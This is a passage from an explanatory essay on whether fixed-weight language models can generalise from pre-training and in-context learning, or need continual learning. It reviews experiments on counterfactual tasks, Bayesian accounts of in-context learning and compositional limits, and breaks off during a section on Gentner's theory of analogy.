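# Generalisation from pre-training alone, learning by analogy, and the case for continual learning

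## How models learn before and after release, and the argument in question

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train a model in stages and then release it. After release, the numbers that hold its knowledge normally stay fixed, no matter how many people use it or what they tell it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the result as a mostly static artifact in a world that keeps producing new information. Some researchers conclude that a model will not cope reliably with unfamiliar situations until it can keep learning while people use it. Whether they are right depends on what a released model can still pick up, and the terms for describing that are easy to confuse.

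### Pre-training, weights and the context window

A neural network is roughly a very long formula that turns an input into an output through many layers of multiplication and addition. The adjustable numbers in the formula, called weights, start out random. Training changes them little by little until the outputs come close to what the developer wants.

Pre-training is the first stage and uses the most text. The developer cuts a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network predicts each token from the ones before it by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gave probability p to the token that came next, its error on that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The training program then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight slightly in the direction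 that lowers it. The network learns grammar and geography from this process, without being given rules or facts separately, to the extent that they help it predict.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now heads Safe Superintelligence, discussed this stage in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*. He said its strengths are that it uses so much data and that nobody has to think hard about which data to choose. He also said it is very difficult to work out how a model relies on the data, so any given mistake might come from something the data happened to cover poorly.

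A model that has been through only this stage is a base model. Its lasting knowledge is in its weights. Beyond that, it can use only the text in its context window, the limited amount it can take into account at one time. This includes the user's request, any documents that came with it, the conversation so far and the model's own earlier output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a window of one million tokens, roughly a dozen novels, for that model, which was released in June 2026. The page gives January 2026 as the end of its training data, so the model can know about something that happened in March 2026 only if text about it is in the window.

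### What a model can gain after pre-training

There are several ways to add to what pre-training gave, and they differ in what they change and in how long the change survives.

| Way of gaining something | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | The weights, before release | As long as that version of the model |
| In-context learning | Only the text in the window | Until the text leaves the window |
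| Written reasoning | Only the text in the window, which the model extends | Usually until the answer is finished |
| Notes and retrieval | Files or a database outside the model | Until deleted, but with effect only when a passage is back in the window |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a small addition to them | Until someone removes or replaces it |
| Test-time training | Some of the weights | Often only until the next problem |
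| Continual learning | The weights, on the strict view; outside stores too, on the looser one | Indefinitely, if it works |

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. The developer first trains it on examples of requests with good answers, then trains it further with rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and the training makes answers of the preferred kind more probable. An automatic grade can replace human judgement where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics or programming. Sutskever describes the usual procedure for long tasks: the model takes thousands of steps, its final solution is graded, and that single grade becomes the training signal for every step. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports "substantial post-training" for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September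 2026, and the same is true of practically every model the public uses.

After that the developer freezes the weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a model in a chat that it did well does not change the weights. Developers do release new versions, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* stresses that training and use remain separate phases: a company may collect feedback, fine-tune a new version and test it before releasing it.

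A frozen model can still learn from the text it is given, which is called in-context learning. OpenAI demonstrated this with GPT-3 in 2020. A model shown three invoices in an odd format, for example, will usually produce a fourth in the same format. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes writing an essay with a model passage by passage. Its first suggestions were bad, so he rewrote them and pasted in his own version. After about four paragraphs the suggestions became good, but the model lost what it had learned when the session ended.

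Written reasoning works through the same channel. Before answering, the model writes out intermediate steps, and each step becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next. It can try an idea, find a contradiction and start again. In their survey of the field, *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) insist on persistence as the dividing line, because extra computation of this sort can improve one answer but usually leaves the system unchanged afterwards.

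Whether anything survives then depends on the harness, the software around the model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. A harness can save notes to a file, or search a store of documents for passages that resemble the current question and paste the best ones into the window, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. According to Transformer, when Claude appears to remember a user from last month, it is consulting a separate database of stored chat information. The notes may last for years, but they affect an answer only if the harness or the model finds the right one.

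Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of data, such as a firm's correspondence. A cheap and popular variant, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to add to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the correction might be the product of two thin tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, which means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Transformer compares this correction to a sticky note in a cookbook, and warns that even a great many sticky notes would not turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

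Test-time training also changes the weights, but it trains the model on the test problem itself, before or while the model answers. If a puzzle comes with a few solved examples, the program can briefly train the model on them before it attempts the unsolved one. Other versions need no solved examples. In one that Hou and colleagues describe, the model answers the same question several times, and the program treats the majority answer as correct and adjusts the weights towards it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) includes a variant that resets the weights between inputs, so nothing learned from one problem carries over to the next.

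The goal of continual learning is for a model to keep gaining knowledge and skill through use without losing what it already has. Hou and colleagues give the classical form of the problem. Tasks arrive in sequence, each with its own data, and at step k the model trains on task k with little or no access to the earlier data. The aim is to minimise the total expected error on tasks 1 to k. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. Work in this tradition took for granted that learning happens in the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* defines the goal more broadly, as growing competence while the world changes, and accepts a better prompt or an external memory as a means to it. Whether these methods count as continual learning is disputed.

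According to Hou and colleagues, the weights take the most resources to update of the three places a model can store information, and they give the most stable recall. An external memory takes few resources to write to and is easy for a person to inspect, but the model has to retrieve anything stored there before using it. The context window is the quickest to use and the first to lose its contents.

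### Two readings of "pre-training alone"

Someone who says that pre-training alone does not generalise may be talking only about base models, and mean that a model trained to predict text, without later instruction or reward, cannot handle what is new. But people often use the phrase for any model whose weights stay fixed during use, whether or not it was trained further before release. "Alone" then means without further learning in the weights after release.

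The two readings are easy to confuse, but evidence for one does not automatically support the other. Suppose that a base model fails at an unfamiliar game and that the same model, after training with rewards, masters it with its weights fixed. This result is consistent with the narrow claim, and may even support it, but it is a counterexample to the wide claim. Similarly, repeated failures by base models would show little about the assistants that people actually use, because nearly all of those have been through heavy post-training.

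Patel and Sutskever both intend the wide reading. Patel complains about finished products, which leave the user "stuck with the abilities you get out of the box", and Sutskever's doubts extend to models that have had extensive reward training. The argument below therefore concerns fixed-weight models in general, including those that may reason at length, read long documents and keep notes. It excludes systems that use test-time training, because some of their weights change during use, even if only briefly.

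### The argument

Put as a list of premises, the case for continual learning runs as follows.

1. Use keeps producing situations that the training did not cover.
2. A fixed-weight model copes with such situations only as far as an analogy with its training reaches, and that is not far.
3. What the model learns in context or writes in notes cannot make up the difference.
4. Learning that changes the weights during use can.

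So robust generalisation needs continual learning.

The steps in the argument come from several people, and not everyone in the field finds them convincing. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that continual learning may be less difficult than it seems. It also quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects that simply scaling up present systems will produce something indistinguishable from how people learn continually.

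To illustrate the premises, imagine a scaffolding hire firm that puts an AI assistant in its accounts office. The firm bills from the day the scaffolding comes down, whereas most hire firms bill from the day it goes up. In its system, a job marked "closed" is waiting for an inspector. The yard manager, who works outside the accounts office, must approve discounts. A new human clerk would make mistakes for a week or two, but after a month would follow these practices with little thought.

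Premise 1 is about how such surprises keep arising. No training set contained this firm's habits, and those habits will change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* distinguishes change across space, where a model meets a new domain, from change over time, where the task stays the same but the underlying facts change. The assistant may have to take over payroll, which is a new domain. The yard manager may retire, which changes one fact and leaves the rest of the procedure intact. Prices may rise gradually from year to year. The assistant's own work also affects what it meets next, since a wrongly dated invoice in March can lead to a dispute with a customer in April.

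Premise 2 concerns what the model brings to the job. An analogy matches the relations in two situations so that a conclusion about one can be drawn from the other. The assistant was trained on many hire agreements, and in most of them billing starts when the hire starts. On its first day it will therefore write invoices in good English but wrongly date them from the start of the hire. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*, calls it remarkable that people can carry their concepts to new situations through analogy and metaphor. Sutskever thinks models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and one who does well after 100 hours. He thinks the second will probably have the better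 career, and that today's models resemble the first.

According to premise 3, telling the assistant about the billing date is not enough. A note can convey that one rule, but it may not convey the rest of what the clerk has learned after a month, such as a sense of which foremen report their dates late or which irregularities are worth a phone call. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August 2026, Patel gives the example of students learning the saxophone. One student tries to play, writes down what went wrong and leaves. The next, who has never touched the instrument, reads the notes and tries to play. Patel argues that even an infinite line of such students could not write a text that would let a newcomer play well at the first try, and that at some point the experience has to go into the brain. He also complains that, in practice, when a coding assistant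 condensed a long session into a summary, it would often undo an improvement that had taken effort to find, because the summary had left out the reason for it.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) study a close counterpart to the scaffolding firm in *Learning on the Job*, which puts fixed-weight models to work for a simulated bank. The model starts with none of the bank's rules and has to find them in about 700 interconnected policy documents while it talks to a customer played by a second model. It succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state. Without a memory, it has to start over when the same request comes back. Tablan and colleagues also explain that a firm would hesitate to update the weights instead because it would need training equipment, risk the model forgetting what it had already learned, and have to repeat its safety tests after every update.

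Premise 4 holds that such updates would do what notes cannot. Sutskever imagines releasing something like a very able and eager 15-year-old who knows little and then learns to be a programmer or a doctor, so that the release includes a period of trial and error. Patel's test is whether an AI video editor could, after six months, understand the channel and its audience as well as a human editor would. The premise specifies updates "during use" because premises 1 to 3 count only against a model whose weights never change, and a developer could also change the weights by periodically retraining the model on the firm's records. One of the people behind the *AI 2027* scenario, commenting on Patel's 2025 essay, expected a gradual transition, with an extra round of fine-tuning every week and eventually every day. There is no natural point between yearly releases and daily updates at which continual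 learning begins.

The conclusion is also ambiguous. It could mean that a model needs to learn during a task, to keep what it has learned for later tasks, or to keep it in the weights. A long context window can meet the first need, and a good notebook can meet the first two. Only premise 3 supports the claim that the model needs to keep what it learns in the weights.

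## What counts as a new situation, and how far pre-trained models reach

Premise 2 of the argument is that a fixed-weight model can handle a new situation only to the extent that the situation is analogous to its training. Testing this requires knowing what makes a situation new, and the everyday sense of the word doesn't help much. A customer's email to the scaffolding firm is new in that sense because nobody has written that exact email before, but a model answers it easily because it resembles many others in the ways that matter. A more useful definition would have to specify which resemblances matter, and that is difficult.

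### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

In statistics, whether a test example counts as new depends on the distribution it was drawn from. Suppose each training example is a pair of an input x and an output y, drawn independently from a probability distribution P. A test example is in-distribution if it is also drawn from P, and out-of-distribution if it is drawn from a different distribution Q. For example, a program might generate training examples by picking two two-digit numbers at random and adding them in base ten. Even if it never picked 27 + 62 during training, that sum is in-distribution at test time, because the same program could have produced it. Sums from a program that picks four-digit numbers are out-of-distribution.

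Strictly, then, the term describes a source and not a single item. Two sources can both be capable of producing the same item, with different probabilities, and they can differ from each other a little or a lot. It also helps to split the distribution into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

The factor p(x) is how often an input turns up, and p(y | x) is the rule that connects inputs to correct outputs. Either can change while the other stays the same.

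### Four kinds of novelty

When only p(x) changes, the model meets unfamiliar inputs, but the rule relating inputs to outputs stays the same. For example, the scaffolding firm usually hires out forty poles at a time, and then a stadium orders forty thousand. The arithmetic on the invoice is the same, with longer numbers.

A changed rule is a change in p(y | x). For example, the firm bills from the day the scaffolding comes down. Its job sheets look like those of any other hire firm, so the assistant can't tell from them that the usual answer is wrong. It can get the date right only if an instruction or an earlier invoice shows the rule.

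A new combination joins parts that were each common in training but rarely or never appeared together. Suppose an invoice has to start from the dismantling date, subtract a discount the yard manager approved and split the remainder between two contractors. Each step appears in many documents, but perhaps no document contains all three.

A new concept is one that the model did not learn in training and cannot build from what it did learn. Convincing examples are hard to find. The firm's use of "closed" for a job that is waiting for an inspector is a new combination rather than a new concept, because one sentence of ordinary English explains it. Whether a concept counts as new depends on which building blocks the model already has, and nobody has a list of those for a large language model.

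Real cases often mix these kinds of novelty. Addition in base nine changes a rule, but textbooks on number systems describe it, so it is also partly a case of unfamiliar input. The distinctions still matter because a model may handle one kind well and another badly, and the experiments below test different kinds.

### Why the distance is hard to measure, and how counterfactual tasks avoid the problem

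In a toy experiment, the researcher specifies both P and Q and can calculate the distance between them. Outsiders usually cannot do this for a commercial model, because developers seldom publish the training data. Even with the data, they would have to choose between measuring similarity in appearance and similarity in reasoning. For example, a sum in base nine looks almost exactly like a sum in base ten, but the reasoning behind it has more in common with a textbook chapter on number systems, even if that chapter contains no base-nine sums.

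The test itself may also have been in the training data. Gendron, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, tried to reduce this risk by turning visual puzzles into text and symbols, reasoning that web text was less likely to contain them in that form. GPT-4 and the other models they tested did poorly. In one type of problem, the model had to work out from four examples what an unknown function does to a list of numbers, such as swapping the first two entries with the next two. These results are now dated, but it is still difficult to tell memory from reasoning.

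A counterfactual task removes the need for a distance measure. The experimenter takes a task that models do well and changes one convention but keeps the procedure the same. The experimenter only needs to know which version is more common in ordinary text, which is usually obvious. A model that has learned a general procedure should do about as well under the new convention, while one that has learned a habit tied to the usual convention should score lower.

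The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base ten but 100 in base nine, which has no digit for nine, so a column that reaches nine carries over. The right-hand column, 7 + 2, comes to nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The left-hand column is then 2 + 6 + 1, which is also nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1 again. (As a check, 27 in base nine is 2 × 9 + 7, or 25 in base ten, and 62 is 56. Their sum is 81, which is 9 × 9 and is therefore written 100 in base nine.) The steps are the ones children learn for base ten, except that the carry comes at nine.

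Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built eleven pairs of tasks in this way and gave them to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude and PaLM-2. A model might fail in base nine because it ignored the instruction, so each pair came with a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer changes under the new convention. For arithmetic, the model had to name the next whole number after a given one. The table gives some of GPT-4's results when the prompt asked it to think step by step.

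| Task and changed convention | Usual convention | Changed convention | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base nine | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a Python program returns, with list positions counted from one instead of zero | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal, with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Giving coordinates for objects, with the compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
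| Finding the card that completes a set in the game SET, with one rule inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Logical deduction, with premises that contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

The chess result is worse than it looks, because half the openings were legal and random guessing would have scored about 50%. GPT-4 could say where the swapped pieces stood but could hardly use that information. In logical deduction, however, most of the ability carried over. Wu and colleagues therefore place reasoning and reciting on a continuum rather than choosing between them, as their title suggests one must.

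Two details support the idea that GPT-4 relied on habit. It did better in bases eight and sixteen (60.2% and 74.0%) than in bases nine and eleven (38.6% and 56.5%). Eight and sixteen are further from ten, but they are far more common in text because programmers use them. And when the numbers grew from two digits to four, accuracy fell more in base nine (from 38.6% to 14.6%) than in base ten (from 98.2% to 83.4%).

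The method's weak point is its assumption that the two versions are equally hard. Sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average. A musician naming a note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then transpose, which adds a step. People might also do worse under a strange convention if they had to hurry. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that people would recover given enough time. None of these points could plausibly explain a fall from 98% to 9%, though they could explain some of the smaller gaps.

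These scores come from models of early 2023 and don't show what a model released in 2026 can do. Even in 2023, worked examples in the prompt closed most of the gap in base-nine addition without any change to the model's weights. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 48.1% with one example, 67.0% with two and 88.4% with sixteen.

### In-context learning as inference over known tasks

An influential explanation of why examples help so much is that they help the model identify which of the tasks it already knows is relevant, rather than teaching it a task. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed this idea mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that each training document has a hidden concept, θ, which governs how its text continues. In short biographies, for instance, a name tends to lead to a nationality and then to an occupation. To predict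 the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" is unlike any biography, but the model can use the same inference to identify the link from name to nationality, and it continues with "Polish".

In symbols, the model's prediction is an average over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) p(θ | prompt) dθ

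The first term under the integral is what the output would be if θ were the right concept. The second is how probable θ is in the light of the prompt, and Bayes' rule gives it as

p(θ | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | θ) p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the prior, the probability the model assigns to the concept before processing the prompt. In this account, the prior comes from training. Each further example multiplies the weight of every concept by how well that concept predicts the example, so the concept that fits best soon has most of the weight.

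Some invented numbers show how quickly this can happen. Suppose a model gives base-ten addition a prior of 0.999 and base-nine addition a prior of 0.001, and the prompt contains the line 27 + 62 = 100. That line has a probability of, say, 0.9 under base nine and 0.001 under base ten, where it could only be a misprint. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding probability gives 0.0009 for base nine and 0.000999 for base ten, so a single example raises the probability of base nine from 0.1% to about 47%. A second example of the same kind raises it to 99.9%.

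If the prior for base nine had been exactly zero, the product would have stayed zero however many examples the model saw, because zero times anything is zero. This makes premise 2 precise: a fixed-weight model can identify any task in its repertoire, however rare, but no task outside it. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's predictions approach the best possible ones as examples accumulate, provided that the prompt's concept belongs to the training family and that each example adds more information about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples destroy.

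They also tested the theory by training small networks on about ten million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt, as the theory predicts. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five other concepts. It also failed when the networks were trained on a single concept, which makes sense, since training on one concept doesn't teach a network to tell concepts apart.

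The theory that examples only select a task partly fits GPT-4's results in base eight and base nine. One worked example raised its accuracy in base eight from 60.2% to 97.3%, while base nine needed sixteen to reach 88.4%, as one would expect if the more common task had the higher prior. But the prompt had already named the base, and GPT-4 passed the comprehension check nine times out of ten, so it could usually identify the task without examples. The examples seem to have given it a reliable way of doing the task, which the theory does not really explain.

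There is other evidence against taking the account literally. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply prior knowledge for statistics, cites work which found that these models violate the martingale property. Under this property, if the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian forecaster that samples the next example from its own forecast should not expect its later forecasts to drift in any particular direction. Language models' forecasts do drift, which suggests that the models approximate Bayesian inference at best.

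### How many training tasks it takes to reach new ones

The argument from zero probability depends on what the prior contains. If it contains only the tasks in the training data, the network cannot solve any unseen task. If training produces a broader prior that covers the general type of task, the network could solve unseen tasks of that type. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to tell which kind of prior a network has learned.

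Their tasks are simple, each defined by a list w of eight numbers. An example consists of another list of eight numbers, x, and a target, y. The target is the sum of the products of matching entries in w and x, plus random noise. The network receives up to sixteen examples that share the same w and has to predict the target for the next x. Each training run uses a fixed set of M tasks, and the experimenters vary M across runs. They then test the network on tasks outside that set.

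For this problem one can write down the best possible predictor under each kind of prior. With a prior that contains only the M training tasks, the best guess at w is an average of the training tasks, in which task i has a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of squared errors of task i on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in most of the experiments. A training task whose squared errors add up to 2 more than another's therefore gets about one fiftieth of its weight. With a prior that covers every possible w, following a bell curve, the best guess is ridge regression, a standard method of fitting a line:

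ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X holds the example inputs, y the targets and I is the identity matrix. This formula makes no reference to the training tasks at all. The two predictors give different answers on unseen tasks, so the experimenters could check which of them the network resembled.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the predictor based only on those tasks, doing very well on them and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it behaved more like ridge regression, and it crossed a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, more training on the same tasks made the network fit them more closely and do worse on new ones, whereas above it, more training on the same tasks improved its performance on new ones.

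This result is surprising because the training did not reward it. Even with 32,768 training tasks, a predictor based only on those tasks has the lowest possible error on the training distribution, and the network's error was higher. Raventós and colleagues found that the network also did better than a smoothed version of that predictor, tuned to do as well as possible on new tasks, so it was not just blurring the training tasks together through lack of capacity. The threshold also grew slowly with the difficulty of the problem. It roughly doubled each time the length of w doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially.

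The paper's title calls this non-Bayesian, which is true only relative to a prior limited to the training tasks. Ridge regression is the Bayesian answer for a prior that covers every w. So the formula of Xie and colleagues can still hold if we drop the assumption that the trained network gives zero probability to tasks absent from training. If the training tasks are varied enough, the network acquires a broader prior than its data strictly justify.

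Every new task in this experiment was another list of eight numbers, used in the same way. In terms of the four kinds of novelty, the rule changed, but it came from a family of rules that the training had sampled thousands of times. The experiment therefore doesn't show that such a network can learn arbitrary tasks.

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, studied what happens outside the family of functions a network was trained on. They trained networks with 9.5 million weights on mixtures of different kinds of function. One mixture combined linear functions that depend on all twenty of their variables with linear functions that depend on only two. The network trained on this mixture did nearly as well on each kind as a network trained on that kind alone, so it could work out from the examples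 which kind it had been given. Networks trained on only one kind did badly on the other.

Another mixture consisted of straight lines and waves, and a network trained on it could continue either. The experimenters then gave it points from a weighted sum of the two, a wave that climbs along a slope. Its predictions were reasonable when either the line or the wave dominated, but erratic and unsupported by the examples in the prompt when both had substantial weight. The Bayesian account predicts this, because a forecaster who believes that every curve is either a line or a wave gives zero probability to a sum of the two. Nothing in the training suggested that they could be added.

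The same paper also varied how rare a function was in the training data. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and only about a hundred of the billion or so training sequences had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The network did well on fairly rare frequencies but broke down as they became practically absent from the training data. It showed no sign of having learned the general idea of a wave, which would apply to any frequency.

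Not all researchers agree that the limit lies here. The 2023 survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* describes work in which transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, imitate a Bayesian predictor and also generalise to classes of function that were not in their training. Whether a transformer generalises to a new class probably depends on how varied its training was and how the new class relates to the old ones.

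### New combinations of known parts

A wave on a slope is a new combination, the kind of novelty that matters most in practice, because most unfamiliar work consists of familiar steps in a new order. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) asked how much a network gains from already knowing the steps.

In the main task, the solver is given a row of short words. From the current word, the solver jumps to the word that begins with its last two characters, then repeats the process from there. At each stop, the solver writes down the word immediately to the right. As decoys, these right-hand neighbours also have endings that match other neighbours. The task needs only three skills: moving one place to the left, finding a match and moving one place to the right. Each skill appears in a simpler task of its own, such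 as copying the row, copying it backwards or following the matches without the neighbours.

Thomm and colleagues trained networks of 150 million weights, built like Meta's LLaMA models, on the simple tasks and the combined task together. If a network reused what it had learned, the combined task should have needed few examples, or at least fewer than all the simple tasks put together. It needed about ten times as many. With 300,000 examples, accuracy on the combined task was still zero, and the network mastered it only with a million. Leaving the simple tasks out of the training made hardly any difference. Three other tasks, including multiplying long numbers, also needed more examples than their parts combined. For comparison, the researchers wrote a small search program that already had the three skills and only had to find the right order for them, and it learned the combined task from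 a single example.

The failure was partial. A smaller network learned the task from 300,000 examples when training also graded it on intermediate results. A network that had learned the combined task also needed fewer examples to learn one of the simple tasks, so it had learned some of the parts, though very inefficiently.

The paper also tested already trained models, using only the information in the prompt. GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro scored 0% on the paper chase with eight examples, and did no better with a description of the task and a demonstration of every step. GPT-4 reached 19% when it could write and run code.

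*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) raises a related doubt about chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out step by step. Its hypothesis is that the model produces text resembling the reasoning in its training data, so the steps will be sound only when the problem also resembles those in the data. To test this, the researchers trained language models from scratch in an artificial environment, so that they knew exactly what the training data contained, and then changed the task, the length of the problem or its format. Written reasoning worked within the training distribution but broke down under all three changes.

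That is good evidence about models trained on narrow data, but weaker evidence about models trained on most of the public web. In the regression experiments, a network trained on 64 tasks behaved in a qualitatively different way from one trained on 32,768 tasks of the same type, and only the first was limited to the tasks it had seen in training. An experiment with a small artificial world may include too few kinds of task to cross a similar threshold.

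### What training on instructions adds, and whether in-context learning is learning

Post-training might extend a model's reach beyond what pre-training gave it. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, compared base models with versions of them that they had trained to follow instructions. They made 90 of these versions from two LLaMA-2 models and one Mistral model, with 7 to 13 billion weights, using material from 37 tasks. Base models tend to ramble when given only a question, so their prompts included worked examples, while the tuned models received the question alone.

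Across tasks, the two sets of scores had a statistically significant positive correlation. On problems unlike anything in the tuning material, the tuned models solved only those that the base models could also solve when given examples. When the experimenters translated the prompts into Scottish Gaelic, both kinds of model did badly. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that tuning helps a model understand what it should do, but that the model stays within limits set by its pre-training data.

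This correlation does not fully support the conclusion, because some tasks are harder than others and any two models will tend to do worse on the same ones. The experiments also cover only further training in which a model imitates good answers. Training with rewards for solving long problems, which the study did not include, may have a different effect. The study does show that, for models of this size, evidence about base models carries over fairly well to lightly tuned versions. The two readings of "pre-training alone" can therefore be nearly equivalent for such models, though one cannot assume this for the heavily trained assistants of 2026.

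*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tests learning from the prompt more directly. Under its strict definition, a learner has learned a task if its error stays below a set limit, with high probability, even when the test examples come from a different distribution than the ones it learned from. The definition doesn't require a change of weights, so in-context learning can qualify, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

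The experiment covered four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5) and nine tasks, with 1.89 million predictions per model. The tasks came from computer science, such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of zeros, whether it contains a certain pattern, or whether a list of moves leads through a maze. They used artificial symbols so that the models couldn't rely on what they knew about words. Each prompt held up to 100 examples. The test cases came from five sources, one identical to the source of the examples and four increasingly different from it.

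Examples did help, and the best results usually needed 50 to 100 of them, far more than the handful people normally provide. With that many, replacing the words of the instructions with random ones gave nearly the same accuracy, so the models must have been inferring the task from the examples. This suggests that in-context learning involves more than recalling a known task by its name.

But accuracy was uneven across tasks. The models averaged 94% on finding a pattern in a string and 63% on checking a path through a maze, although a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory can do both. Traditional statistical methods beat the models' average on half the tasks where the two were compared. Accuracy fell slightly as the test cases became less like the examples. It fell nearly three times as steeply when the prompt asked for written steps, although that style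 of prompt was also the best on four of the nine tasks. de Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, but not a robust one.

### Which results survive better models

Someone who doubts premise 2 can respond to most of this evidence by pointing out that the models were small, were trained in a toy setup, or had to answer without the long written reasoning that later models use. This response is stronger against some experiments than others.

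Thomm and colleagues also tested o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, on the paper chase. When it was given a description of the procedure and wrote out its reasoning, it solved 70% of the problems on which GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro had solved none. Its weights were fixed too, so having fixed weights does not in itself prevent a model from making the combination. However, o1-preview still could not work out the task from examples alone and needed the description.

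The answer also weakens the evidence from the counterfactual scores. The prompts did ask GPT-4 to think step by step, but adding a sentence to a prompt does much less than months of training with rewards for correct reasoning. In base eight, that sentence lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 60.2%. De Wynter's study deliberately excluded models with built-in reasoning. De Wynter conjectures that they would do better but still be uneven and sensitive to a change of source, which leaves the claim untested on the models that matter most today.

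A larger model can learn better from its prompt, but it also needs more varied training to handle new tasks. In the artificial-text experiments of Xie and colleagues, accuracy rose from 60% to 85% as the network grew from four to sixteen layers. In the regression experiments, however, giving a small network more capacity increased the number of training tasks it needed before it could handle new ones, presumably because it could memorise more of them.

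If we can learn little about language models from toy experiments with lines and waves, the same is true of the encouraging result with 32,768 regression tasks, and Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to divide web text into tasks and count them. It is more reasonable to treat both results as evidence of what this kind of network can do in principle, and to look for the same pattern in real models.

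In both, success depends on how densely the training data covered similar tasks. This holds for regression with artificial data and for GPT-4, which does better in base eight than in base nine. The reply doesn't challenge this pattern, since a larger and more varied training set would improve results for the same reason. It does undermine the second half of premise 2, that the reach "is not far". That was a judgement about particular models, and in two cases from the same studies, additional text brought a model with fixed weights most of the way to succeeding at a task it had been failing. The added text was sixteen worked sums in one case and a long stretch of reasoning in the other.

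The other finding that survives is that networks need many examples to learn combinations, which is awkward for the argument as a whole. The network that needed a million examples of the paper chase was learning by changing its weights, as premise 4 recommends, and not from a prompt. A large pre-trained model would probably need far fewer examples than a small one starting from nothing. Still, a clerk who already knows how to date an invoice, apply a discount and split a bill can usually do all three together after being told once. These experiments suggest that training the weights is a poor way to get a network to do the same.

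## What learning by analogy consists of

How much premise 2 rules out depends on what counts as an analogy. The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a strict definition in *Structure-Mapping* (1983). She begins by observing that the number of shared features is a poor guide to how good an analogy is. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something, whether or not both are cylindrical. Similarly, "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is as good an analogy as "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

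### Objects, attributes and relations

In this theory, people think of a situation as a set of objects with two kinds of statement about them. An attribute describes a single object, as in yellow(sun). A relation connects two or more objects, as in attracts(sun, planet). Higher-order relations connect statements, and the most useful is cause.

An analogy carries statements from a familiar situation, the base, to a less familiar one, the target. People first pair up the objects in the two situations, normally one to one, so that the sun cannot stand for the nucleus in one statement and for the electron in the next. They then drop the objects' attributes and keep the relations between them as far as possible. They prefer relations that belong to a connected system, especially one held together by higher-order relations, a preference Gentner calls systematicity.

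Gentner's main example is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the hydrogen atom to the solar system, in which the sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to the electron.

| Solar system | Atom | Does it carry across? |
|---|---|---|
| yellow(sun) | yellow(nucleus) | No, it is an attribute |
| hotter than(sun, planet) | hotter than(nucleus, electron) | No, it is a relation but has no link to the others |
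| more massive than(sun, planet) | more massive than(nucleus, electron) | Yes |
| attracts(sun, planet) | attracts(nucleus, electron) | Yes |
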